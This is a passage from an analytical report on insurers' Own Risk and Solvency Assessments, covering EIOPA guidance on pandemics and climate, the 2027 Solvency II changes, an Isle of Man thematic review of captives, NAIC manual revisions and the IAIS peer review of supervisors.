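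The statement has more to offer on what an insurer should do once its risks have changed. EIOPA wanted insurers to keep asking whether they needed a new ORSA outside the annual cycle. Possible triggers included:

- a material change in market or credit risk, such as a downgrade or default;
- a material change in results from the types of insurance that the pandemic affected most;
- a major change to the business model, products or plans.

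The insurer could discuss the decision with its supervisor and could limit the new assessment to the areas that had changed, for example by checking only whether it still met its SCR. Limiting the scope makes a quick update more practical, but an insurer that limits it too much may miss how one problem affects another.

EIOPA asked insurers with material exposure to test scenarios of several degrees of severity, in most cases covering at least three years. A scenario could include claims for cancelled events and interrupted business, lawsuits over whether policies covered the pandemic, and customers cancelling their cover. Insurers also had to consider limits on dividends and on support from their group. If an insurer might breach its SCR within three months in a scenario, or fall below its own solvency target, it was expected to plan a response and check that it could still use that response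 in a crisis.

EIOPA's advice about policy wording is an example of how an ORSA could lead to a decision. EIOPA suggested that insurers use the assessment to check whether their contracts needed clearer terms or exclusions. An insurer that had checked this in 2019 could have rewritten its policies before the claims arrived. EIOPA adopted the statement in June 2021, by which time every insurer on a yearly cycle had already been due to complete at least one ORSA since the pandemic began. The advice came too late for the first round of decisions, though EIOPA intended it to apply to similar events in future.

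### Does common guidance crowd out an insurer's own risks?

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, had opposed the statement from the start. It argued in *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) that existing law already covered most of the requirements, and that a pandemic was not a new risk in itself because it acted through risks insurers already had, such as a fall in share prices. It worried most that insurers would concentrate on complying with the guidance and pay less attention to their own significant risks.

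This could well happen, because a risk team has limited time and will probably write the chapter the supervisor expects before it investigates something nobody has asked about. Guidance that follows a crisis also tends to direct attention to a repeat of that crisis. EIOPA's *Consultation on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* called for a balance between clear expectations and the insurer's freedom to conduct its own assessment.

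But the 2017 findings weaken the objection. EIOPA's earlier guidelines had left the method to each insurer, and many relied on the standard formula, which is more uniform than any guidance on pandemics. The claim that a pandemic only affects existing risks also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that it affects many of them at once. The Irish review of the same year found that many insurers still tested their risks one at a time.

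Insurance Europe also objected to a trigger based on insurers' internal solvency limits, because the law contained no such concept. It wanted the statement to refer only to a fall below the SCR, but EIOPA's final text kept a reference to the insurer's own target. That was sensible, because an insurer that waits to act until it breaches the SCR has fewer remedies left.

The federation took a more favourable view of guidance in 2026, when EIOPA proposed to shorten its Solvency II guidelines. The plan would delete about 83 of 294 guidelines, including some on the ORSA (Hadjistyllis, 2026, *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*). EIOPA considered some of them redundant because new law covered the same matters, and others unnecessary because the practice was well established. Insurance Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under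 Solvency II* (2026) supported removing duplication but warned that deleting useful explanations could raise costs and make supervisors less consistent, particularly for small insurers and newcomers. On the ORSA, the federation wanted it to remain clear how insurers should use the assessment in strategic decisions.

These positions are compatible, because insurers may reasonably dislike a new document about one event and still value general guidance around which they have built their procedures. But the later response concedes that common guidance can help an insurer with its own assessment. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) went further in its general comments, arguing that practice may be well established precisely because the guidelines exist, and could decline as staff leave and supervisors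 forget the reasons for it.

### Climate scenarios become common

Climate change shows more clearly what guidance can achieve, because EIOPA checked the results. In an opinion published in April 2021, it asked insurers to assess whether climate change posed a material risk to them. Those with material risks were to test at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming well above it. The opinion set out what supervisors should expect and created no new rules. EIOPA added practical guidance in 2022 and examined insurers' progress in 2024.

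EIOPA published the results in July 2025 in its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change*. In 2021 most insurers had not used climate scenarios in their ORSAs, but most of those in the sample now did. They considered physical risk, such as damage from storms and floods, and transition risk, meaning possible losses from the move to a low-carbon economy. Many quantified the effects, and a growing number linked the results to specific management actions, which addresses one of the criticisms from 2017.

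The sample covered about 85% of the market by size but only about 26% of insurers, so the average insurer in it was about 16 times as large as the average one outside. "Most" of the sample could be little more than 13% of all insurers. The exercise therefore shows that climate scenarios have become normal at large insurers, but not whether small ones use them. EIOPA acknowledged that it might need to do further work on smaller firms.

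The change is still substantial for three years, and it suggests that supervisors can get insurers to take up a subject without a binding rule. But insurers had reason to start early even without EIOPA's guidance, because the European Commission had committed in July 2021 to proposing a law that would require climate scenarios.

Insurers found long-term scenarios the hardest part because they lacked good data, their models were uncertain, and their business plans covered only a few years. An insurer that plans three years ahead may have no decision to make that depends on its estimated losses in 2050. In some parts of the market, the results still had limited influence on strategy and capital planning.

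### Similar exposures, different conclusions

EIOPA also found that insurers in some countries reached different conclusions about materiality from insurers with comparable exposures in other countries. Differences in risk did not seem to explain this fully. EIOPA suggested that insurers might be using different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition, and that poor data had probably contributed, but it had not yet established the causes. National supervisors may have asked insurers for different things, or the exposures may have been less alike than they looked.

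Two careful insurers could disagree about whether the same risk is material. In an invented example, each has €100 million of capital and would face €40 million of claims from a severe flood, of which reinsurers would pay €34 million. The first insurer looks at the loss before reinsurance, which is 40% of its capital, and calls the risk material. The second looks at the €6 million it would pay itself, which is below its threshold of 10% of capital, and calls the risk immaterial.

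Both methods are defensible, but only the first insurer goes on to test a scenario in which, after several bad years, it can buy reinsurance for just half of the loss. It finds that the flood would then cost it €20 million. The second insurer would lose the same amount but never runs the test, because it ruled out the risk by assuming that its reinsurance would continue.

In any regime where firms decide which risks are material, they make that decision before the detailed analysis, when they know least about the risk. A firm that wrongly calls a risk immaterial skips that analysis and may not discover its mistake until the loss occurs. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, since the firm discovers it after doing some unnecessary work. But because calling a risk immaterial saves work, firms have an incentive to make the more dangerous mistake. A lab faces a similar choice when it decides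 which dangers its framework will track.

A supervisor in such a regime should spend much of its effort on the risks that firms have dismissed. It can ask each firm for its threshold, its estimate and the size of the risk before accounting for safeguards, then compare firms with similar exposures. It can also have some of the firms that found no material risk run the full analysis. If many of these analyses reveal large losses, the firms' thresholds are too high or their first estimates are poor. Counting how many firms report a material risk is much less useful, because the count may reflect their definitions more than their exposure.

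A single threshold for all firms would remove some of the disagreement, but it would bring back the weakness of the standard formula, because every firm would overlook the same risks if the threshold were wrong. A common way of measuring exposure is a better compromise. Each firm could still reach its own conclusion, and a supervisor could see whether two firms differ in their risks or only in their judgement.

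### The rules from January 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) turns much of this guidance into law. Its main changes to the ORSA apply from 30 January 2027.

| Subject | Article 45 before the change | Amended directive |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Regularly, and after a significant change in risk | Every year, and after a significant change; usually every two years for small, simple insurers |
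| Economy and markets | Not named | All insurers analyse them, including inflation, pandemics and climate change |
| Insurer's own effect on the financial system | Not named | Required if the supervisor asks and gives reasons; small, simple insurers exempt |
| Ability to pay claims on time in a crisis | Not named | Required |
| Climate change | Not named | All insurers assess materiality; those with material exposure analyse two scenarios at least every three years, except small, simple ones |

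Pandemics are now on a list that every insurer must consider, so a supervisor can check whether the next ORSA omits them. The list also includes other mass-scale events, which gives insurers some reason to consider disasters other than the last one. When insurers review their climate scenarios, they must consider how well their earlier tools and principles performed, though this is less than a full back-test.

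The directive lets each insurer decide whether its exposure to climate risk is material, and sets no numerical threshold. The insurer must demonstrate its conclusion in the ORSA and state in its annual public report whether its exposure is material. Outsiders will then be able to see where similar insurers reach different conclusions, although they won't learn why from a yes or no alone. The directive also requires EIOPA to draft minimum standards and reference methods for measuring sustainability risks, which could make insurers' conclusions easier to compare.

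Small, simple insurers must judge whether climate change is material, but they need not run the scenarios even if they conclude that it is. They can also publish a shorter report in two years out of three. These exemptions save them much work, but make mistakes harder to find at the firms that EIOPA's climate exercise revealed least about.

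## The Isle of Man: what 93 insurers said about their own assessments

The Isle of Man, a self-governing island in the Irish Sea, has many small, simple insurers. It lies outside the European Union but has ORSA rules much like those in Solvency II. Between September 2023 and February 2024 the island's supervisor, the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority, sent a questionnaire to its low-impact non-life insurers, and 93 replied. Its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) gives percentages for most of the answers, which the Irish and European supervisors seldom did.

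The authority then asked ten of the 93 for further documents and carried out a desk-based review of them. It chose the ten based on risk and made sure they covered all the island's insurance managers, the companies that run insurers on their owners' behalf. Since April 2023 it has supervised low-impact firms mainly through thematic reviews like this one instead of inspecting them individually.

### Who the insurers are

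Most of the 93 insurers were captives. The Bank of England's *A tailored regime for captive insurance* (2026) describes a captive as an insurer that a company or other organisation owns to insure its own risks. A supermarket chain, for example, might own a captive that pays for fires in its shops and buys reinsurance against the largest ones. The captive's owner is therefore also its main customer.

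Isle of Man law calls captives class 12 insurers. At the time of the review, the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Insurance Regulations 2021* (2021) let them insure related parties, mainly companies in the same group and their staff. They could also insure an outsider with ties to the group if the outsider was wealthy (more than £10 million for a person, £3 million for an organisation) and agreed in writing after being warned that captives are more lightly regulated, which might increase the risk. Other business could make up no more than 1% of premiums.

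The authority did not publish the number of captives, but its percentages imply at least 68. All of the about 49 insurers that looked only one year ahead in their ORSAs were captives, as were about 19 of the 24 that looked three years ahead. At most 25 of the 93 insurers were therefore of other kinds.

The ORSA rules are in the authority's *Corporate Governance Code of Practice for Insurers 2021* (2021), which relaxes some of them for captives. A captive does not have to check whether the capital formula suits its risks, and it sends the supervisor only a summary of its ORSA unless the supervisor asks for the full report. It may look one year ahead instead of three, but only if it depends on its group for business and cannot meaningfully forecast that business three years ahead. The code gives captives no specific exemption from reverse stress tests or from assessing their own risk management.

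### What the insurers answered

| Insurer's answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The board steered the assessment, challenged the results and approved the report | 100% |
| The firm's risks do not deviate materially from the capital formula | 100% of those that had to check |
| The report links risks, risk appetite and capital needs | 99% |
| The report includes forward-looking stress tests | 98% |
| The ORSA assesses the firm's own risk management | 72% |
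| The report includes a reverse stress test | 71% |
| The firm considered capital for needs beyond the legal minimum | 52% |
| The firm assessed material risks qualitatively | 49% |
| The ORSA looks more than one year ahead | 47% |

The code requires boards to steer and challenge the ORSA, in nearly the same words as the question, so an insurer that answered no would have admitted a breach. The insurer's directors must also certify each year that it complied with the code, apart from any exceptions they list. The word "challenge" is also vague enough that a board could truthfully answer yes if one director had questioned one figure.

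Only non-captive insurers had to compare their risks with the formula's assumptions. None found a material deviation, though only 70% of them had obtained any actuarial input into the ORSA. They also had a reason to find no deviation, because the code requires an insurer that finds a material one to quantify its effect on capital, while an insurer that finds none can give just a qualitative argument. Overreliance on the formula was also a common fault in the European Union's first ORSAs.

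Insurers can less easily say yes loosely to the questions lower in the table. For example, the supervisor can ask for an insurer's report and see whether it contains a reverse stress test. Insurers also gain nothing by wrongly denying that they did the work, so the lower figures are probably more reliable. Any error is more likely to make them too high, since some of the 71% may have run reverse stress tests that could not fail, as some Irish insurers did. Ordinary stress tests don't fit this pattern, because they take work and 98% of insurers reported them, but a single simple scenario is enough for a yes.

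All the insurers said that their board had challenged the results, but about 27 had no reverse stress test and about 26 had not assessed their own risk management, which makes the unanimous answer look weaker. Assessing risk management is the first purpose the code lists for an ORSA. Some boards may have discussed the omission and accepted it for a good reason, but a yes doesn't show whether they did.

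There is a similar doubt about the answers on capital. Almost every insurer said that its report linked its risks to its capital needs, but 48% had not considered what resources they might need beyond the legal minimum. The authority reminded insurers not to substitute the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) for their own estimate. Most had set a capital target above 100% of the SCR, and a significant number had chosen 150%. Insurers with different risks probably did not reach the same round number by analysing those risks. The authority asked each insurer to base its target on its own business and record the reasons.

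Some captives with a one-year horizon said that their future business was uncertain, which is close to what the exemption requires. Others simply cited the code, although the code allows the shorter period only if the captive shows that certain circumstances apply to it.

### Why uniform answers carry little information

An answer helps a supervisor only to the extent that good and bad firms would answer differently. Suppose that of 100 insurers, 50 have boards that really challenge the ORSA and 50 have boards that approve whatever they receive. All 50 good boards say they challenge it, and so do 48 of the others. Before reading the answers, the supervisor would give any one insurer a 50% chance of having a good board. A yes raises that chance to 50 out of 98, or 51%.

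If the supervisor instead asks for a dated minute showing what the board changed in the assessment, perhaps 40 of the good boards and only 10 of the others can supply one. The chance that an insurer has a good board is then 80% (40 out of 50) if it supplies the minute and 20% if it can't.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds after a yes = odds before × (share of good firms that say yes ÷ share of bad firms that say yes)

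The ratio in brackets is about 1.04 for the question about challenge and 4 for the request for a meeting minute. If the ratio were exactly 1, the answer would not change the supervisor's belief, whatever it was before.

These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If poor boards on the Isle of Man usually admit it, 93 yeses are strong evidence that few of the boards are poor. But even then, the supervisor can't use an answer that every firm gives to decide which firms to examine more closely.

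The 93 answers may also reflect far fewer than 93 separate judgements. The code allows an insurance manager to act as part or all of an insurer's executive management. A manager that prepares ORSAs for twenty captives from one template would probably give the same answers for all of them. The authority did not publish who filled in the questionnaires.

### When the authority checked another industry's answers

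The ten desk reviews let the authority compare insurers' answers with their documents, but it published no separate results for them, so readers can't tell how many answers matched. It also warned that the review was not a comprehensive examination and that a lack of comment did not mean approval. In the authority's announcement, *Authority publishes findings of ORSA thematic review*, its head of prudential supervision, Andrew Kermode, said that most insurers "appear to have put in place the appropriate frameworks". That statement does not address how well the frameworks work.

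The authority did publish such a comparison for trust and company service providers, firms that set up and run trusts and companies for clients. These firms must write their own assessment of the risk that someone uses them to launder money or finance terrorism. The *Isle of Man Trust and Corporate Service Provider Thematic Report* (2023) gives the answers of 106 firms to the authority's questions. All but one said they had the required assessment, and 99 said their documents reflected their customer base. The authority was surprised that only 67 had a policy or procedure for giving it a copy.

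Inspectors then read the assessments of 70 of these firms, and a second *Isle of Man Trust and Corporate Service Provider Thematic Report* (2024) gives the results. The law lists seven factors that an assessment must consider, and 92 of the 106 firms had said they considered them all. One factor is what the firm has learned from rating the risk of each customer. Only 57% of the inspected firms complied on this factor, so about 30 did not. At most 14 of those 30 had not claimed to consider every factor, so at least about 16 had claimed to consider this one but did not meet the required standard. Also, 86% of firms had said they updated the assessment every year, but inspectors found some "annual" reviews up to 23 months apart, with one in January and the next in December of the following year.

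The authority chose the 70 firms partly by risk, so the whole industry may have done better. Of the 70, 48 had no more than one breach. Some firms failed because they had written too little about a factor, not because they had ignored it. Firms and inspectors may also have had different standards in mind, without any intent to mislead. But the same could happen with insurers, who had to decide for themselves what counted as a challenge or a material deviation.

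### The case for lighter assessments

The insurers' answers can also be read more favourably. The Bank of England considers that captives with a single parent generally pose little risk, because their interests align closely with those of the group they insure, they often have good data on its past claims, and their failure would do little damage outside it. Under the Isle of Man's code, measures should likewise be in proportion to the insurer's nature, scale and complexity.

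On this reading, many of the "no" answers are harmless. A captive that insures only buildings may have no material risk that it can't quantify, and so nothing to assess qualitatively. A captive that holds several times its SCR in cash may need no more capital. The code gives reverse stress tests as an example of a suitable method, and the authority expects them to identify the point of failure "where appropriate", so an insurer without one has not necessarily broken a rule. The formula may suit the insurers that had to check it. A small board may understand a simple business well enough to challenge its ORSA properly in one meeting.

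The "no" answers are also some evidence that the insurers were honest, because if they had wanted only to please the supervisor, so many probably wouldn't have admitted leaving work out. This makes their other answers somewhat more believable, though an insurer can be frank about a missing test and still overrate its board.

Simple businesses can still fail, sometimes in a way that ordinary stress tests miss. Suppose a captive has £5 million in assets, including a £4 million loan to its parent, and its policies limit total claims to £3 million a year. In a stress test with the maximum claims, it has £2 million left. A reverse stress test would show that the captive cannot pay those claims if the parent defaults on more than half of the loan. The parent is most likely to default when it is in financial trouble, which is also when it most needs the insurance money.

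In the review, 37 insurers said their ORSA accounted for the risk of significant loans to their group, for example by testing a default or a cut in the parent's credit rating. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority did not say how many insurers had made such loans, so the number that ignored the risk is unknown. These tests require so little calculation that a captive with a large loan to its parent can't reasonably skip them on grounds of proportionality.

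### A simpler formula and a stricter duty

In June 2026 the authority proposed a simpler capital formula for captives at the request of their trade association. According to its *Consultation Paper Insurance (Class 12 and 13 Valuation and Solvency) Regulations 2026* (2026), the formula would drop the charge for market concentration (the risk of having too much money in one place) and would still leave out catastrophe and operational risk. A captive's own assessment would then have to cover more of the risks that the formula omits.

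The draft *Insurance (Corporate Governance) (Amendment) Guidance Notes 2026* (2026) would take this into account by requiring captives that rely on meeting the SCR to properly assess where its assumptions fall short for their own risks. This requirement would largely replace their current exemption from checking the formula.

The authority also plans to replace the summary ORSA with simpler reporting. Little would be lost, since its *Guidance Notes and Information Concerning the Insurance Regulations 2025* (2025) call for little more in the summary than the captive's conclusions on capital and liquidity. But the authority would still see a captive's full report only on request, so it would have to request some to learn whether captives were following the new rule.

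Respondents broadly supported the proposals, according to the authority's October 2026 update on the *proposed Insurance (Class 12 and 13 Valuation and Solvency) Regulations 2026*. The rules were not yet in force because the captives' association had asked the authority to check whether they were proportionate, and whether they were competitive with a lighter regime the United Kingdom had since proposed.

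## The United States and worldwide: how well supervisors can judge the reports

Asking an insurer for its full report helps only if the reader can tell good work from bad. In the United States, each state regulates insurance, so many authorities read ORSA reports and each sees only some of them. Countries differ even more, and some don't require an ORSA at all.

### The American system

The NAIC writes model laws, which take effect only in states that pass their own versions. It adopted its model law on ORSAs in 2012. A guidance manual explains what insurers should report, and NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026) includes a copy marked with the changes regulators proposed in 2026.

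An insurer is exempt if it collects less than $500 million in premiums a year and its group collects less than $1 billion. An insurer that first exceeds either limit at the end of 2026 files its first report on 2027, by December 2028 at the latest, unless its state sets an earlier date. Two years is a long time to wait for a report from an insurer that passed the limit by growing too fast. A state's insurance commissioner can therefore demand a report from an exempt insurer, for example if its risks are rapidly becoming more concentrated or it is already in financial trouble.

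A group files its report with its lead state, which coordinates the group's supervision. The home states of its insurers can ask for a copy. The report has three parts, on how the insurer manages risk, how large its main risks are, and how much capital the group needs now and over the period of its business plan. State law keeps the report confidential.

In the United States, the chief risk officer, or another executive responsible for risk management, signs a statement that the insurer applies the process described in the report and that the board has received a copy. This is a weaker safeguard than in Europe, where EIOPA expects the board to steer the assessment and challenge its results. The US statement would be true even if the board received the report and never discussed it.

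Commissioners use the report to decide how closely to examine an insurer, and they may examine it less closely if its risk management suits its risks. This gives insurers a reason to take the report seriously, but also to make their risk management look good. The manual advises insurers to consider whether the report demonstrates the strengths of their framework.

### Thin reports and detailed requests

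Elisabetta Russo, the NAIC's adviser on risk management, gave an early public account of American reviewers' findings at a conference in New York in May 2016. She had reviewed 70 of the roughly 200 reports that regulators then held. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, many reports lacked a description of the insurer's business strategy and an analysis of its future risks, and fell short on stress tests of all the key risks. A reviewer who doesn't know the strategy can't tell whether the insurer has listed the risks that its plans create. These were early reports, however, and the magazine didn't report how many had each gap.

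In 2025 the NAIC asked how to improve its manual and received 25 responses from insurers, trade associations, regulators and its own staff. NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026) prints the comments without names, though the content often shows whether they came from the industry or the regulatory side.

Regulators complained that the reports had too little detail. Some insurers had removed a lot of information because the manual called the report a "high-level summary". In the part on risk exposures, entries ranged from a phrase such as "interest rate risk" to a full narrative. Many insurers did not explain how they check their models, although the manual calls for this. One respondent wanted it made clear that the forward-looking part needs figures, not only a general description, which suggests that the gap Russo noticed had not entirely closed.

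Insurers had the opposite complaint, that regulators increasingly asked for detailed breakdowns that took a lot of work and had no other use within the company. They thought these requests were undermining the "own" in the assessment's name.

Both complaints may be justified. A reviewer who can't follow an insurer's reasoning is likely to ask for more data, and the insurer may then compile it only for the reviewer. The survey can't show how common either problem is, because people with a complaint were more likely to respond. Also, some of the thin reports came from insurers that had only recently begun filing.

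### How much capital does each risk use?

The most disputed change in the 2026 revision concerned these breakdowns. Under the draft that regulators published in June, insurers would summarise the capital they allocate to each material risk, now and over their business plan. Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, who co-chairs the group of regulators responsible for the manual, argued that because capital exists to absorb losses, regulators need to know which risks it covers to judge whether an insurer has enough.

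For example, an insurer with capital charges of $80 million for market risk and $60 million for insurance risk needs about $111 million in total, using the European standard formula's correlation of 0.25. The insurer plans to sell its riskier investments and insure more houses on the coast. In three years, the charges will be $60 million for market risk and $80 million for insurance risk, and the total will still be about $111 million. A report with only the total would show no change, although by then a hurricane could do the insurer far more damage.

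The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 94% of the life industry's assets, asked regulators to drop or substantially revise the proposal. It said some insurers manage risk and capital under separate frameworks, so a table matching the two would describe a system they don't have. It also argued that any allocation would be approximate, because diversification, reinsurance and hedging all affect the total. It said this would probably be "an artificial exercise" for life insurers, whose contracts last for decades.

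The same example shows why an allocation is partly arbitrary. The two charges add up to $140 million, $29 million more than the insurer needs, because both risks seldom go badly at once. If the insurer shares out this saving in proportion to the charges, insurance risk accounts for $48 million. If it instead calculates how much less capital it would need without any insurance risk, the figure is $31 million. Neither figure is wrong, but the insurer can avoid choosing between them by reporting the two charges and the saving separately. The regulator will still see that insurance risk is growing.

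Regulators revised the text along these lines. The insurer "should" now show how each material risk contributes to the overall calculation, and it can use its own measure of capital. ACLI had wanted to limit this to insurers that already produce such a breakdown for themselves. Regulators were right to leave out that limit, since it would have excused insurers that have never worked out which risks use their capital.

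The life insurers' objection still has some force. If managers never look at the breakdown, producing it is box-ticking, however useful the regulator finds it. To check, a regulator could ask the insurer for an example of a decision in which managers used the breakdown, such as how much reinsurance to buy.

### Adoption and the filing date

Two groups of regulators unanimously adopted the revised manual on 23 July 2026, according to NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). ACLI still had concerns about the capital breakdown. The parent committee approved the change on 14 August in a single vote on its working groups' reports, a procedure it uses for matters it considers technical and noncontroversial. NAIC members then had ten days to comment before the change counted as adopted. Under the manual's rules, revisions take effect on the following 1 January.

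*July 2026 NAIC-Related Activity* (2026), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, also lists the filing date among the points still in dispute. The revised manual tells insurers to meet their state's filing date if it has one, and encourages them to file early enough in the year for regulators to read the report alongside their annual analysis of the group. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, replied that the existing timing follows insurers' own risk assessment and planning. This concern is reasonable, because a report timed to suit the reviewer may come too early or too late for the decisions it is meant to inform.

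### Examples that turn into rules

At the June meeting, ACLI asked for more examples in the manual, including controls and capital breakdowns. Bruce Jenson of the NAIC answered that regulators are careful with examples because they don't want to be too prescriptive. Yanacheak said he discussed specific questions with the insurer directly.

The industry's letters a month later showed why regulators were cautious. The draft mentioned in brackets that some insurers send a second copy of the report with tracked changes. Regulators' analysts had found such copies helpful. ACLI accepted that the draft didn't require the copies but argued that "the mere suggestion conveys an endorsement", and feared that reviewers would spend their time on trivial edits. NAMIC, the association of mutual insurers, also wanted the remark removed. It worried too that an example about dividends would imply that every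 insurer should treat dividends as a key risk.

If insurers read a remark in brackets as an instruction, they could easily all end up running the stress test that regulators offer as a good example. But guidance without examples can leave insurers unsure what regulators want. Insurers had already misread "high-level summary", and one survey respondent asked whether regulators wanted to see particular scenarios. Regulators can answer such questions privately, one insurer at a time, but other insurers don't hear the answer and another state may give a different one.

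Missouri's insurance department suggested that an insurer that doesn't use complex simulations could list perhaps ten scenarios for the coming year, from the most likely to a very bad shock. It would describe the assumptions behind each one and convert the damage into a loss of surplus, the insurer's assets minus its liabilities. Insurers would get guidance on how to present their scenarios but would still decide for themselves what could go wrong. Missouri also noted that many insurers measure capital in their ORSA with the American regulatory formula, which doesn't show the range of events that might hit them. Regulators left the suggestion for drafting groups that were due to start in September.

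### States that check each other's reviews

One survey respondent, evidently a regulator, was unsure what an excellent account of risk exposures would look like, because state regulators see only their own insurers' reports, not the whole industry's. Confidentiality in the American system encourages insurers to write frankly, but it also limits how many reports a reviewer can learn from.

The NAIC tries to address this by having states examine each other's work. It scheduled a review in Kansas City for 25 to 27 August 2026, with six states participating and a seventh observing. Regulators were to evaluate how colleagues in other states had reviewed ORSA reports, including how they used the standard review template and whether they used the results in their wider financial analysis. This could reveal a fault that no single state would notice, such as a reviewer who praises every report.

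The NAIC planned to share the good practices from the exercise with regulators only, and it has not published any results. There may be good reasons to keep details about individual insurers secret, but the NAIC wouldn't have to name an insurer or a state to publish how often the visiting reviewers disagreed with the original ones. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether two American regulators would reach the same opinion of the same ORSA.

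### The worldwide peer review

The IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) assesses how far 67 supervisors around the world follow the IAIS's standards on insurers' risk management. These supervisors make up 42% of IAIS members by the count the review used. Each supervisor completed a questionnaire, and seven experts used 55 of its answers to rate it on 16 standards. Supervisors could comment on their draft reports and correct errors if they had evidence.

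| Rating | All 16 standards together | The standard that requires an ORSA |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7% (5 authorities) | 64% |
| Largely or partly observed | 91% (61 authorities) | About 8% |
| Not observed | 1% (1 authority) | 28% |

The first column makes authorities look worse than they are, because an authority counted as fully observant only if it met every standard that applied to it. An authority with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 16 standards would meet them all only 19% of the time. Many countries were also still putting into practice the demanding requirements on liquidity and recovery planning that the IAIS had added in 2019.

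The 28% for the ORSA standard is harder to dismiss. It is about 19 authorities, and the IAIS reports that a significant number of authorities did not require insurers to carry out an ORSA regularly. Only one authority failed overall, so at least 18 of the 19 were rated "partly observed" or better for their supervision of risk management as a whole. A country can therefore have a respectable overall rating without a working ORSA requirement.

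The true share worldwide may well be higher, because authorities chose whether to take part and those with weak rules had less reason to volunteer. Participation was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 25%, while every country in the North American region was represented. All four US states that took part were rated "largely observed".

These ratings mostly measure whether a supervisor has the right rules and procedures. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can recognise a poor ORSA, because the experts worked from the supervisors' own answers and made no visits. All seven experts came from authorities among the 67, so they knew the work well but may have been inclined to accept practices like their own. Only IAIS members can see the ratings of individual authorities, so a policyholder can't look up their own supervisor's rating.

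The answers do describe some promising ways of reading an ORSA. One Western European supervisor looks for outliers by comparing the severity of scenarios and the assumptions behind them across insurers with similar businesses. A supervisor in the Offshore and Caribbean region checks whether the ORSA's results influence the insurer's strategy, and meets the chief risk officers of its most important insurers every year. Both supervisors check the report against something the insurer did not write for them.

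### Learning to write and to read an ORSA

The IAIS draws lessons from countries that have introduced the ORSA in its July 2026 note on building a solvency regime. Insurers may at first see the ORSA as a compliance exercise. The IAIS found that they engage more deeply when supervisors require senior managers and the board to participate actively, and that meeting with the board to discuss the findings helps. Early trial reports also let insurers and supervisors learn before much depends on the result.

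This is the experience of supervisors who want the ORSA to succeed, and the note has no figures to support it. It is at least consistent with the Irish reviews, where the process improved after the first reports but some weaknesses in substance remained.

Insurers that outsource their first report miss the chance to build their own expertise. They may also mislead the supervisor, because a consultant's polished report makes them look more competent than they are. Asking the managers to explain the report's assumptions in person would soon show whether they understand them.

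The IAIS reports that supervisory staff may not fully understand the purpose of the ORSA, which leads to inconsistent reviews. It recommends continuous training and a quality check on the reviews. Many supervisors use a checklist, which helps a new reviewer notice that a reverse stress test is missing, but to notice that a test was too mild, the reviewer also needs to know how large a loss the insurer could bear.

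Weak reviewing can produce the box-ticking that supervisors complain about. If an inexperienced reviewer checks only that every heading is present, insurers have little reason to do more than fill in the headings.

### Candour and the fear of punishment

As the IAIS warns, insurers that fear punishment disclose less. Suppose an insurer has found a serious weakness and expects disclosure to cost it $1 million in extra questions and inspections. If it hides the weakness and the supervisor finds out, the cost will be $5 million. An insurer that cares only about money will disclose if the chance of discovery is above 20%, because 20% of $5 million is $1 million. A supervisor can encourage disclosure by making it cheaper, penalising concealment more heavily, or getting better at finding what insurers hide. Training reviewers improves detection, so it makes insurers more candid even if the penalties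 stay the same.

An insurer can also avoid choosing between disclosing a weakness and hiding it by never running the test that would reveal it. A supervisor therefore can't rely on trust alone and has to insist that insurers run the difficult tests.

A supervisor also cannot promise to do nothing with what it learns. If an ORSA shows that a storm would leave policyholders unpaid, the supervisor has to act, and the insurer will bear the cost of more capital or reinsurance. But the supervisor can promise to treat the insurer better than if the supervisor had found the problem itself. For example, it could give the insurer more time to fix the weakness and penalize only insurers that concealed one.

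The peer review describes two supervisors who used their powers. One in Western Europe stopped an insurer from paying dividends because the insurer had not explained its capital and liquidity position well enough. One in Asia-Oceania imposed extra capital requirements on insurers with significant weaknesses in governance, risk culture and risk management. The dividend ban is the better model for encouraging candour, because it penalised an insurer for saying too little. If the Asia-Oceania supervisor learned of the weaknesses from frank reports, other insurers may have decided to write less frankly.

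Confidentiality gives American insurers one less reason to hold back in their reports, since competitors, customers and investors don't see them, but insurers may still fear the regulator. It is hard to know whether confidentiality makes American insurers more open, because outsiders can't read their reports and compare them.

### Standard or free formats

American regulators require three sections in the report but no template, and the manual rejects a standard set of stress conditions for every insurer. ACLI and NAMIC strongly support this freedom. They argue that the report should reflect how each company manages risk, and that a uniform presentation could hide what is distinctive about each one.

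According to the IAIS, this freedom makes reports long, complex and difficult to compare, and supervisors need many hours to read them. Some regulators in the NAIC's survey wanted a checklist for each section because insurers overlook requirements buried in the manual's text.

Peru's experience shows both the benefits and the limits of a standard format. In 2024 its supervisor ran a first pilot in which insurers filled in common templates. Each insurer had to present:

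- a baseline scenario, using the official capital formula;
- a free scenario, in which it could use its own models;
- the effect of interest rates rising or falling by one and two percentage points.

According to the IAIS, the templates made the reports much easier to analyse, and the common formula made it possible to compare insurers. But in the free scenario, insurers used their own models mainly for spread risk, the risk that bonds lose value because investors demand a higher return for the chance of default. Most of the exercise therefore used the official formula, with some adjustments for each insurer, and could easily have missed a danger that the formula leaves out. This was a first attempt, and insurers may make more use of the free scenario as they gain experience.

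Supervisors can learn things from a free format that a template would hide. If an insurer considers several disasters at once without being told to, the supervisor learns something about that insurer. Once a template requires a combined scenario, every insurer will supply one, including those that don't see the point. The supervisor can then compare the insurers' figures, but has lost one way to tell the insurers apart.

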